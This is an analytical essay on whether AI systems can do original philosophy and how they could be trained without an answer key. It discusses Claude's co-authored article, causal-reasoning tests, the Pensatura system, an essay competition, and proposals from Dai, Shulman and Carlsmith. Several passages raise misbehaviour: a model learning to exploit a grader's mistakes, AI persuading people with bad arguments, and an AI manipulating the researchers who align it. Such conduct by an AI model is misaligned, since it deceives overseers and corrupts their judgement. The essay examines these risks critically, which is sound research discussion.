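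Critics complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsily written. Svensson replies that this problem is not new in philosophy. Clumsy prose makes an argument harder to assess, but it doesn't show that the argument is bad. Goldstein's post about the article had drawn more than 340 comments by late September, though the discussion soon turned to what philosophy is for. This attention doesn't show that the article made an advance, since people would have discussed it whatever it argued. It would be better evidence if specialists answered its argument in a few years, when an article written by Claude is no longer news.

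Even then, Goldstein might deserve most of the credit. If the thesis is the new part, the advance is his. Claude may have made a small advance if the thesis is familiar but some of the arguments for it are new, provided Goldstein didn't develop those arguments himself. Comparing Claude to a PhD student doesn't settle the matter, because in many sciences a student who carries out a supervisor's idea becomes a co-author, often the first one, whereas philosophy students normally have to find their own thesis. Claude did more than assist, since it supplied some of the content of a published article, but the record so far doesn't support calling its work more than a contribution.

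In February 2026, Goldstein was still waiting for good philosophy that owed much to AI. By August, Goldstein was saying that good use of AI increases the number of new, important truths people discover. A single article can't test this claim, because nobody knows what Goldstein would have written in the same time without Claude.

### Causes in neuron diagrams

It is easier to separate the human part from the AI part in a study of causation. Philosophers who want to define "cause" test their definitions on neuron diagrams, which David Lewis made popular. The neurons are just circles that can be on or off, and they have nothing to do with brains or with the networks inside language models. In one of the most discussed diagrams there are five of them:

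- If C fires, D fires, and D then makes E fire.
- If A fires, B fires, and B then makes E fire.
- But if C fires, B can't fire.

Suppose that A and C both fire. D fires, C blocks B, and E fires because of D. Nearly everyone would say that C caused E to fire and that A did not.

It is hard to find a definition of causation that agrees with the judgment that C caused E. The simple definition, that C caused E if E would not have happened without C, fails here because if C had not fired, A would have set off B, and E would have fired anyway. Similarly, a hospital's lights are on because of the mains supply even if a generator would have started up had the mains failed. Philosophers call this early preemption.

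A natural repair is to test one link at a time. Without C, D would not have fired. Without D, E would not have fired, because C had already blocked B. So C caused D, D caused E, and C therefore caused E. But the repair gives the wrong answer for another diagram, in which A starts a chain that makes E fire unless F fires. C makes both B and D fire. B would make F fire, but D prevents it. If A and C both fire, then C causes D, D keeps F from firing, and F's not firing allows E to fire. Every link passes the test, yet C doesn't seem to have caused E, because it only removed a threat that it had itself created, like someone who throws a ball at a window and catches it before it hits.

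In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 diagrams into text and asked models whether the last neuron fires and why. They took many of the diagrams from a 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall and added their own variations. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini in February 2025.

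On the early preemption diagram, GPT-4 answered that E occurs because of D, which C caused. Vervoort and Nikolaev marked this correct, and it is, but GPT-4 also wrongly wrote that A prevents B from occurring. On the diagram where C creates and removes the threat, GPT-4 concluded that E does not occur, because F did not occur. But only F could have stopped E, so F's absence means that E does occur. GPT-4 made this mistake before reaching the philosophical question, since the rules alone determine whether E occurs.

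Vervoort and Nikolaev conclude that these chatbots can already identify causes correctly in cases that are "hotly debated in the literature". The right answers are less impressive than this sounds, because philosophers largely agree on what makes E fire in the first diagram. They debate which definition explains the obvious answer, and the models weren't asked for a definition. The test was also small, and Vervoort and Nikolaev say it was meant to illustrate a method, not to give reliable statistics.

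The two authors came up with the definition themselves. They needed a standard for marking the models' answers where intuition is uncertain, and no published definition covered enough diagrams. They found that the simple rule already works for causes one step before the effect, such as D, but that earlier causes, such as C, are more difficult. Their definition picks out the intuitive causes, early and late, in all the diagrams they studied, though they don't claim that it covers every causal situation. Paul and Hall had surveyed the field and thought the prospects for a simple, unified theory of causation were dim, so a definition that worked this widely would be an original advance.

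The definition needs a harder test first. Vervoort and Nikolaev used their variations of the diagrams both to find the definition and to check it, so we would expect it to fit them well. They took the answers from Paul and Hall where they could and used their own judgement elsewhere, and the definition matches every answer. New diagrams drawn by someone trying to refute the definition would be better evidence, and a computer could generate many of them.

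Vervoort and Nikolaev write that interaction with advanced AI was "at the origin of a new philosophical result". This is true in the sense that the models' answers led people to notice that they needed a better definition, which people then wrote and checked. By the simple rule, the models may well count as a cause of the definition, but they didn't think of it.

### Pensatura

In the comments on Lowe's claim about PhDs, the philosopher Ben Levinstein described trying to get a committee of language models to write a philosophy paper without human help. Some models wrote and others criticised. When he used o1, the committee's work became less and less coherent, with technical frameworks that made no sense and made-up theorems. He banned technical topics and switched to Claude.

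Clay and Ontiveros are now trying something similar on a much larger scale. In 2023 they argued for AI tools but set aside machines that do philosophy themselves, because they thought such machines were further off. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) says the pair were not optimistic enough and describes Pensatura, a system they have started to build.

Given a philosophical question, Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. For each argument, it records the premises, the conclusion and a separate claim about how the premises support the conclusion. This support claim can have its own reasons and objections.

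The case of Henry and the barn shows why this is useful. One could argue as follows:

- Premise: Most people who hear the story say that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn.
- Support claim: People's reactions to a case are good evidence about what knowledge is.
- Conclusion: Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

Sosa could accept the premise and still reject the conclusion, because he has another explanation for people's reactions. An ordinary essay may leave it unclear whether he disputes a fact or an inference. In a record like Pensatura's, his objection would go under the claim that the premise supports the conclusion, and every other argument that relied on people's reactions could refer to the same dispute. Pensatura also keeps rival interpretations of a text with their sources, and separates what an author argued from later improvements. If it ever produced a good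 new argument, this record could help people trace the argument's origin.

Clay and Ontiveros report a working prototype that does these things, uses Lean to check arguments it has formalised, and has some machinery for assessing probabilities. For now it works on philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give to a system that helped design the tests it has to pass. Clay says the project already uses about 2 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1.5 billion words, and expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

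Clay's larger ambition is "philosophy on demand", meaning judgments good enough to challenge the best philosophers on a question and quick enough to inform decisions in policymaking, medicine and other fields. He calls the prototype more impressive than he ever imagined in 2019, when he first got access to GPT-2, but expectations from 2019 are a modest standard now. He is also asking philosophers to help work out when the system's philosophy should count as a success, which is sensible but means the project has no agreed measure of quality yet. A record of premises and objections would look much the same even if most of the objections were as empty as the one about E. J. Lowe's circle.

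Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, introduced Clay's post with doubts about treating philosophy as a search for answers. He also thinks the technology would be philosophically important if it came close to working.

### Would more computing power be enough?

David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, accepts much of what sceptics say about the present. AI prose is often atrocious, he writes, and models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He also says that there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem, so he presumably doesn't count Leo-II's contradiction. He is optimistic anyway, and his argument does not depend on better models:

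1. Questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in others.
2. AI systems can follow these connections, formalise theories and look for counterexamples on a scale that people can't match.
3. The limited inventiveness that AI has already shown in mathematics is enough for this work.
4. So AI systems with enough computing power can lead people to solutions of philosophical problems.

Strohmaier is surely right that the areas depend on each other. A question in metaphysics may depend on what a word means, on what people can know, or on physics. This makes broad knowledge valuable, but it also means that uncertainty in one area carries over to others. If an answer depends on ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. A system that found every connection might mostly show how many unsettled questions each answer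 depends on.

Formalising theories at scale would be useful if the translations were accurate, but Oppenheimer and Zalta found it hard to translate even one argument accurately. A system that mistranslated many theories could generate counterexamples to versions that nobody holds, and Lean would not detect the mistranslations.

To show that AI can be inventive, Strohmaier cites a model that disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry and another that found a new algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. People could check both results. He anticipates this reply and names decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology as the most promising areas, because more of the work there can be checked. That seems right, within limits. A program could confirm that a decision theory recommends a certain choice in a strange case, but whether the recommendation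 is absurd enough to refute the theory is a matter of judgement, as it is with Henry.

For other areas, Strohmaier suggests that AI could consider thousands of positions, combine philosophers' recorded judgements in different ways, and find which positions can reach a rational equilibrium. The results would depend on how it combined the judgements. Suppose three philosophers consider two premises: that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, and that nobody ever has this ability. Together these imply that nobody has free will.

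| | Free will requires the ability to do otherwise | Nobody has this ability | Nobody has free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ben | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Carla | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each of the three sets of judgements is consistent, but a vote on the premises implies that nobody has free will, while a vote on the conclusion gives the opposite result. An AI could usefully find thousands of conflicts like this, but somebody would still have to answer the further philosophical question of which method of combining judgements to trust.

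Strohmaier also claims that results improve with more computing, because there is always another counterexample to consider. But Zagzebski's recipe already supplies as many counterexamples to analyses of knowledge as anyone could want, and epistemologists would learn very little from the thousandth. More computing helps most when a system can recognise its best ideas. GPT-5 still misjudged many critiques in the test by Cooper and colleagues, and a longer search gives such a model more chances to pick a bad argument.

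His forecast is more convincing if philosophy has a more modest aim. In the discussion of Kaufman's polemic on Leiter's blog, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers accumulate results even though they don't settle the big questions. For example, they know that behaviourism, roughly the view that being in pain is a matter of behaving in certain ways, is hard to reconcile with Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans, who feel pain but never show it. Philosophers find such results largely through what Jimenez-Cordero calls "combinatorial mapping", in which they try objections against a view, or variants of the view against the objections, until something works. The main obstacle is the number of combinations, so Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it and perhaps become superhuman. If so, AI could come to drive a large share of research in Strohmaier's sense and make many original advances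 without making free will any less disputed.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley have organised a competition that should provide better evidence than individual reports. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, but some human guidance was allowed. Entrants had to explain in a report how they produced each essay. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

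The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne, Cian Dorr, Branden Fitelson, Kenny Easwaran and Herman Cappelen. Several of them work on decision theory or formal epistemology, two of the areas Strohmaier considers most promising. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can distribute another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought Research is funding the competition.

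The most informative outcome would be an essay whose argument the judges consider new and worth answering, and a methodology report showing that the entrant supplied little more than a topic. That would come close to refuting the claim that AI cannot make an original advance. The reports may be as important as the essays, because an entrant could have given the model an unpublished idea, and the essay alone wouldn't reveal it.

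Selection is a subtler problem. Suppose that only one in 500 of a model's essays is any good. An entrant who generates 1,000 of them has about an 86% chance of getting at least one good essay, because

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86.$$

If an entrant in an essay competition has a model write many essays, reads them all and submits the best, the model has written a good essay, but a person has recognised it. If another model chooses the essay, AI has done both. A prize-winning essay could come from either method, but the second would be much stronger evidence of AI's philosophical judgement.

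The prizes will show only which entries were best, since somebody wins even if all the essays are mediocre. The judges' comments on whether they would recommend an essay to a journal would be more useful. But the judges know they are reading AI-generated work, which might make them too harsh or too generous. The blind ratings in the study by Meng, Ye and colleagues suggest they are more likely to be too harsh.

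A disappointing result would be fairly weak evidence against AI. The prizes are small compared with the cost of a project like Pensatura, and the entries may not include the best methods. A winning method might only fix weaknesses that AI companies would soon have fixed themselves. Even if the judges admire an essay in January, it will take longer to find out whether other specialists use its argument, answer it or forget it.

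## Can AI learn to do philosophy without an answer key?

Developers now rely heavily on automatic marking to make AI reason better. A program can mark thousands of answers to a mathematics problem in seconds, but the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition have three months to assess the essays and may disagree about which are good. The checking objection starts from this difference.

Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. The training software makes the reasoning in those two attempts more probable and the reasoning in the other six less probable. Now suppose the question is whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn. Five attempts answer that he doesn't and three that he does, but the software has no correct answer to compare them with. Developers could reward the majority answer, but this would only strengthen the model's existing tendency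 to give that answer. They could ask people which attempts they prefer, but people sometimes prefer a bad argument that is well written.

A fuller version of the objection goes like this:

1. AI improves fastest where software can check its answers.
2. Software can't check philosophical answers, and people's approval is a poor substitute.
3. So AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or programming.
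4. People will miss many of its philosophical mistakes, since they have no answer key either.
5. So people should not rely on its philosophical answers.

Cooper and colleagues found that longer reasoning barely helped models judge philosophical critiques. This fits line 3, although those models date from 2025. The conclusion depends more on line 4, because people can allow for a weakness they can see.

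### Wei Dai and the six-fingered hands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has pressed this worry for years. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares doing philosophy to drawing hands. Image generators of the time could produce beautiful landscapes but drew people with six fingers. Hands were hard because they take many poses, each picture shows only part of a hand, and most hands in the training pictures were small and blurred. Philosophy has similar problems. Good examples are scarce and make up a tiny share of the training text, and a lot of other text is labeled "philosophy" but doesn't help.

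But developers had advantages with hands that they lack with philosophy. They could take more photographs, they knew how hands work, and anyone could spot a bad hand at a glance. Dai acknowledged in a later comment that by 2025 the generators drew hands much better, but added that leading models still couldn't count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten, the usual number for a pair of hands, and a fourth answered twelve.

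One commenter pointed out that "no training data" could mean either that good philosophy exists and people can recognise it, but collecting it takes a lot of work, or that people can't tell good philosophy from bad, so there is nothing to collect. Dai gives some weight to both. Cooper and colleagues' experts largely agreed with each other, which counts against the second possibility, at least for single arguments. Their agreement doesn't show that people can recognise a good answer to a whole question.

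Another critic asked why philosophy should need special attention, since models could learn it from the existing literature and human feedback. If they remained bad at it, the critic argued, people would notice and not put them in charge, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic added that if the problem is that bad answers can look good, economic policy has the same problem.

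Dai replied that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies, but he is more worried about philosophical mistakes that become permanent. For example, future technology might let people lock in their current values, and many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He also fears that AI systems built to persuade will produce bad philosophical arguments that people don't know how to resist. The critic is probably right that people would notice gross incompetence, but it would be much harder for them to notice when an AI that argues better than most philosophers is wrong about something important.

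Forethought, the research organisation funding the essay competition, asked Dai in a June 2026 interview whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. AI's mathematical results this year have made the question more pressing because they show how far a skill can advance when software can check the work.

### Copying philosophers or understanding philosophy

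Dai thinks AI developers are in this position because metaphilosophy is so undeveloped. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. It is painfully slow, but as far as he can tell, it may work on any kind of question. It also helps people deal with unfamiliar questions, such as whether insects deserve moral concern. Philosophers can go on answering each other's arguments indefinitely, without anything like a mathematical proof to end the dispute.

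He compares this to a theoretical computer devised by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can change its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and leaves the right answer. But it gives no signal when it has made its last change, so a reader can never be sure that the output is final.

Dai distinguishes two ways of building an AI that does philosophy. Builders of a black-box system draw on human philosophers' minds without understanding what doing philosophy consists of. Builders of a white-box system would first have to understand philosophical method well enough to write it as an algorithm. Mixtures are possible, but today's language models are close to the black-box end, since they learn from what philosophers have written and nobody has programmed a philosophical method into them.

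Two different rules can agree on every example so far. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will expect 32 next, because each number doubles the last. But the next number is 31 if the nth number is the most pieces a disc can be cut into by joining n points on its edge with straight lines. An AI that copies philosophers might likewise match them on every familiar question but differ from them on new ones. Dai sees no good way to rule this out without knowing the method philosophers follow.

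He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of what one has learned. Evaluation is the easiest to copy, because experts can supply ratings. There are far fewer examples of people coming up with important new ideas, and the gradual change in a philosopher's outlook happens mostly out of sight. A model can learn from Gettier's three pages, but not from any cases he discarded or from the way his paper changed what other epistemologists found convincing.

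A few people have attempted the white-box route. Thane Ruthenis, in AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, wants to formalise the mental algorithms by which people validly break up a system or a body of data. On this account, philosophers marked out the boundaries of physics, and physicists have mostly not had to think about them since. This plausibly describes how a new science begins, but it is hard to see how it would help with Henry and the barn. The white-box approach is also awkwardly circular, because an account of philosophical method is itself philosophy, so nobody could check it against an answer key.

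### Is philosophy so different from science?

Dai's worry would be less serious if philosophy used much the same methods as other subjects, and Timothy Williamson thinks it does. His *Armchair Philosophy* (2019) starts from the point that nobody objects to mathematicians working in armchairs. Their proofs rest on unproved axioms. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that people believe the axioms because they can see that the consequences are true. They choose a few simple principles that explain many separate facts, which is also how physicists argue for a fundamental theory. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and Williamson thinks philosophers can use it too.

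Some subjects, such as biology, are too messy for simple laws, so researchers build simplified models instead. To find out why species don't have three sexes, biologists might write down rules for three-sex reproduction and calculate what goes wrong. Philosophers similarly build models of knowledge, meaning and choice. Williamson argues that people see no progress in philosophy because they expect it to discover laws, and that today's models are far better than those of 1950.

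He also thinks thought experiments aren't special. To say that Henry lacks knowledge is to say that someone in his situation wouldn't know he was looking at a barn. People make similar judgements every day, such as what would happen if they took a later bus, and they would choose badly if those judgements were usually wrong.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if the methods of philosophy and science overlap heavily, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, as Williamson believes, many copies of an AI could work on its problems side by side. The post nevertheless considers Dai more likely to be right. A commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand so much less about how it works. Philosophy has no equivalent of logic and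 set theory, which describe mathematical reasoning fairly exactly, or of Solomonoff induction, a formal rule favouring simple explanations of the evidence, which does something similar for science.

Even if Williamson is right about the methods, that may not help much with the checking. He compares philosophy to the choice of axioms in mathematics, which a proof checker doesn't check. Mathematicians manage without a check because they already agree on what the axioms should imply, and would reject any set that implied 2 + 2 = 5. In ethics people often disagree about the implications as well, so one philosopher may reject a theory for an implication that another admires. An AI could practise on everyday judgements, such as what would happen if someone took a later bus, since some of these have checkable answers, but no observation shows whether Henry knows.

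A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) proposed getting the feedback from practical life. The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, so good philosophy needs regular contact with reality and should make its practitioners more capable. They expected building a company to reduce their confusion about philosophy more than thinking hard in isolation would. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and the commenter replied that it had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding their own values.

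That seems believable for decision-making, since a bad way of making decisions tends to lose money. It works less well for ethics. A company can profit from treating animals cruelly, but its profits don't show whether the cruelty is wrong.

### Knowledge that nobody selected for

Bentham's Bulldog offers a different kind of reply in the July 2026 guest essay for Forethought. It is an argument from what people already know:

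1. People know many things that they can't verify, including some philosophical ones.
2. Evolution didn't select people for getting philosophy right. It selected them for reproducing, and philosophical ability came as a by-product of general intelligence and intuition.
3. Developers can aim at philosophical ability much more directly than evolution did.
4. So AI should eventually be able to know such things too, and probably more of them.

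Besides the stars beyond the visible universe, the easy examples include the fact that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago complete with false signs of age. Others are more philosophical. Philosophers now know that logical positivism is false, according to the blogger, although serious philosophers once believed it. (Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or experience could verify it.)

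Perhaps people know such things only because the answers depend on human attitudes. If what is right is simply what people would want after ideal reflection, they would naturally have some idea of it. The blogger replies that this can't explain knowledge about whether God exists or about the nature of time, which don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Also, we can at least partly check what people would want in other circumstances, so AI should find questions about attitudes easier.

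The weak point is the step from the easy examples to the hard ones. The essay also lists the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem as something its author knows. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog is sure the answer is one third. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* cites people who insist on one third as an example of how easily philosophers get stuck in wrong answers. One of them must be mistaken about what philosophers know, and the commenter's point was that nothing forces the mistaken side to notice.

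The argument therefore gives no way to tell which confident people, or which confident machines, actually have knowledge of this kind.

The blogger suggests that AI might acquire philosophical ability simply by becoming more intelligent, as humans did, but is unsure. Better reasoning might only make a set of beliefs more consistent, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong if they start from wrong assumptions. Another hope is that a world full of very intelligent AI systems would think of better ways to train for philosophy, but the blogger concedes that designing such a method could require the ability it is supposed to produce.

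The blogger's 60% estimate is a personal judgement based on these considerations, and it gives no date. The essay also makes the more modest claim that even an AI that misses the right answers to important moral questions would probably get closer to them than humans do. This is easier to believe, but nobody could measure how close either came without knowing the right answers.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

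The most direct way to train a model without an answer key is to have experts rate arguments, as they did for Cooper and colleagues, without saying which side is right. Developers would then train a grader on these ratings and use it to train the model, as they do with other human feedback. The model could earn full marks for defending either side of the debate about free will.

Experts mostly agree on the ratings, which is a great advantage of this approach. But a search for arguments that score well also finds bad arguments that the grader mistakenly scores highly. Suppose a model generates a million arguments, of which 100 are good, and the grader accepts every good one and one in 1,000 of the others. It will accept about 1,100 arguments, about 1,000 of them bad. Training makes this worse, because the model gradually learns which kinds of bad argument the grader accepts.

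In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai raises a related worry about the tempting shortcut of copying only how philosophers evaluate arguments and letting a computer search for whatever scores best. This shortcut leaves out how philosophers come up with ideas and how their standards change. A grader trained on ratings from 1960 might have marked Gettier's paper down for relying on far-fetched stories, since its training data would have included few examples of a brief story overturning a definition.

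Philosophers from different traditions can disagree about whether a piece of writing is good philosophy at all, so a model trained on one tradition's ratings would learn that tradition's taste.

Even a perfect grader of individual arguments wouldn't settle a philosophical question, because someone would still have to weigh the good arguments on both sides.

### AI that grades the next AI

Human experts can only take this so far, because sooner or later the model's arguments will be too difficult for them to grade. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes a ladder:

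1. Philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade an AI's reasoning, paying as little attention as possible to whether they agree with its conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the AI until it is somewhat better than most philosophers.
3. That AI grades the next generation, which becomes better still.
4. The new generation grades its successor, and so on.

The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which they often can. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of recent decades, did excellent work that they couldn't have done themselves. The blogger thinks it would be a bit surprising if the gap between recognising and producing suddenly closed at a higher level, though it might.

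The ladder can fail even if the gap never closes, because mistakes can build up. If each handover has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that later generations can't detect, the chance of completing ten handovers without one is only about 60%. A small bias could also grow. Suppose the philosophers slightly overrate elegant theories. The first AI learns to produce elegant theories and to rate them highly, so it rewards its successor for even more elegance. After ten generations, the arguments may be very elegant but have little to do with the truth, and no human could follow them well enough to object.

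Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the blogger for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed the opposite danger, that graders might penalise moral conclusions for seeming weird and so settle on mediocre ones. In 1800, for example, many educated people would have taken an argument for votes for women as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong.

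The essay itself considers the deeper problem that philosophical skill may not favour any particular conclusion. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian would then be equally good philosophers and never agree. The blogger replies that anyone competent enough in biology can see that evolution happened, and that enough philosophical competence may likewise reveal that certain moral theories are true. But biologists had fossils to look at, whereas graders who deliberately ignore conclusions would have no equivalent evidence, and it is not obvious that more skill makes up for that.

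### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman, who discussed AI and intractable philosophical questions in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, has proposed a plan that uses an answer key from other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog considers this plan arguably the most promising. Developers would build several extremely capable AI systems, each with its own rules of reasoning. Some, for example, would give more weight to intuitions or favor simplicity over fitting every piece of data. The developers would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as math and physics problems and forecasts of future events. They would then ask the systems with the best record philosophical questions and trust the answers.

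The plan fails if the checkable questions don't test the part of a method that matters for philosophy. For example, a researcher might be able to spare a human patient some pain only by causing slightly more pain to a pig. One candidate principle, the simple one, is that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them, which implies that the researcher shouldn't do it. The other is that human pain matters considerably more, which implies that the researcher should.

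Two AI systems use identical methods except in one respect. Both start by treating the plain principle as five times as probable as its rival, because it is simpler. Both then learn that nearly everyone who hears the case feels that the patient comes first. The cautious system doesn't trust moral reactions much, and treats this one as twice as likely to occur if the rival principle is true as it would be if the plain one were. The trusting system treats it as twenty times as likely. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the odds in favour of the plain principle become

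$$\frac{5}{1}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{5}{2} \quad\text{(cautious)}, \qquad \frac{5}{1}\times\frac{1}{20}=\frac{1}{4} \quad\text{(trusting)}.$$

The cautious system now gives the plain principle a probability of about 71% and advises against hurting the pig. The trusting system gives the principle 20% and recommends going ahead.

If both systems were tested on 10,000 questions in mathematics, chemistry and forecasting, they would give the same answers and get the same score, because none of these questions depends on how far to trust a moral reaction. Another million questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

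A defender of the plan could reply that checkable questions do test other kinds of intuition. Mathematicians, for example, have hunches about conjectures, and later proofs show whether the hunches were right. Suppose such hunches are right 80% of the time. If moral reactions are equally reliable, this one is four times as likely under the rival principle as under the plain one (0.8 divided by 0.2). The odds are then 5 to 4 in favour of the plain principle, and the pig is safe. With a reliability of 90%, the odds would be 9 to 5 in favour of the rival, and the pig would not be safe. The answer changes when the reliability passes five sixths, or about 83%. But this argument assumes that moral reactions are as reliable as mathematical hunches, which no test on mathematics can confirm.

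Even so, the plan could achieve quite a lot. It would eliminate systems that are overconfident, ignore inconvenient evidence or can't handle probabilities, and many bad philosophical arguments probably depend on such faults. It could also settle factual questions that ethical ones depend on, such as whether the experiment would help the patient. And it can show exactly where two good methods disagree. In the example, the answer depends on whether people's reactions to such cases are right more than five sixths of the time. Philosophers could then argue about that, perhaps by asking whether people are biased in favour of their own species.

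Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may not be enough without good starting intuitions, but hopes that superintelligent systems would have better ones. People often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a machine need not have the same limitation. The blogger also suggests combining the views of the best systems to reduce the influence of any one system's quirks, and argues that if this plan doesn't work, it is hard to see what could assure people that an AI's answers were right. A commenter on Forethought's site didn't see why that counts in the plan's favour, since people may have to do without assurance.

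### Training AI to do human-like philosophy

All the plans so far assume that there is a correct answer for the AI to find. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, is less sure in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks of philosophy partly as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, where several extensions may be possible and none is objectively right. Whether medical researchers may experiment on pigs could be a question of this kind. People might still care a great deal that AI extends human moral concepts in ways they would endorse after reflection, even if an alien species would extend them differently. Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning "human-like philosophy".

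He divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of human-like philosophy more or less by default, since a superintelligent system would know how humans reason. The main difficulty is getting it to reason that way when it has alternatives.

His best example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is wrong but have no clear account of when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. A very capable AI would face much stranger cases, because it could predict how a person would respond to almost anything it said. It couldn't always ask the person for guidance, because the person might not understand the situation or there might not be time. Even if it could ask, it might predict that the person would say yes if it explained the question one way and no if it explained it another way, so asking would itself be a form of manipulation.

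Carlsmith proposes several kinds of work, most of which developers could begin now:

- Train on excellent examples of human philosophical reasoning, especially of people applying a principle to a new case in real life. He thinks these would be more useful than most academic papers.
- Train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, forecasting and sensitivity to language.
- Have the best human philosophers grade AI reasoning, then use AI assistance to grade reasoning that is too difficult for them.
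- Let AI systems reflect on their principles in a safely contained setting and study where they end up.
- Develop tools for inspecting how a system reasons, so that people needn't judge by the output alone.

He also plans to use AI for as much of this as possible, which makes him calmer than Dai. Developers would first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't turn against people, which he thinks requires little subtle philosophy, and then use it to help with the rest. He doesn't think anyone needs to solve metaphilosophy in advance, because people have always had to work out the next few steps without knowing all the later ones. He also thinks many philosophical mistakes are harmless, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The exception that worries him most is manipulation, because the AI helping with the research would already be in a position to manipulate the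 researchers.

The proposal reduces the checking problem, since people can at least ask others whether they endorse an answer, though Carlsmith accepts that the problem remains. Nobody can yet test a forecast about 2040, but people can test the same forecaster on next month's events. In ethics, researchers never get such feedback. They can observe that opinion has changed or that a consensus has formed, but not whether the consensus is right.

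Asking for human-like philosophy also means accepting human failings. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Carlsmith's target is somewhat better, because he means the philosophy people would endorse after reflection, not what they prefer today. But people might still disagree after reflection, and he doesn't try to say whose version an AI should follow. He regards that as the same question as whose values an AI should serve.

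In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai accepted that there might be no right way to do philosophy and wished more people were studying that possibility. Another commenter argued that if there is none, work on metaphilosophy is even more urgent, because people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating the reasoning to something smarter than themselves.

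### Trusting what independent systems agree on

If no single method is trustworthy, people could use several and rely on the answers they have in common. Bentham's Bulldog suggests doing this with different AI systems and with the different plans, so that people would trust an answer more if both the ladder and Shulman's tests led to it. Where the systems disagreed, people would keep an open mind.

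Agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose three systems each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and that their mistakes are independent. When all three agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 0.93.$$

This result depends mostly on the three being independent. Suppose instead that on half of the questions all three repeat an assumption from the same training texts, which is also right 70% of the time. They will agree much more often, but when they agree, they will be right only about 76% of the time. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of human writing, so the second case is probably closer to the truth. Williamson makes the same point about people, arguing that even if every human being gave the same verdict on a thought experiment, an innate bias could have made them all wrong.

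A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested in 2019 that researchers should build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether they keep agreeing with each other and with people who have had time to think in protected conditions. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as most of them found an answer acceptable and not disastrous. This is a lower standard than knowing the truth, but it might be enough for deciding what to do.

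Dai thought the suggestion could work but was much riskier than the options he preferred. There might be classes of philosophical problems on which all the models fail, and nobody would test for them because nobody has thought of them yet. He would rather give some of the best philosophers and AI researchers a safe place to work without time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

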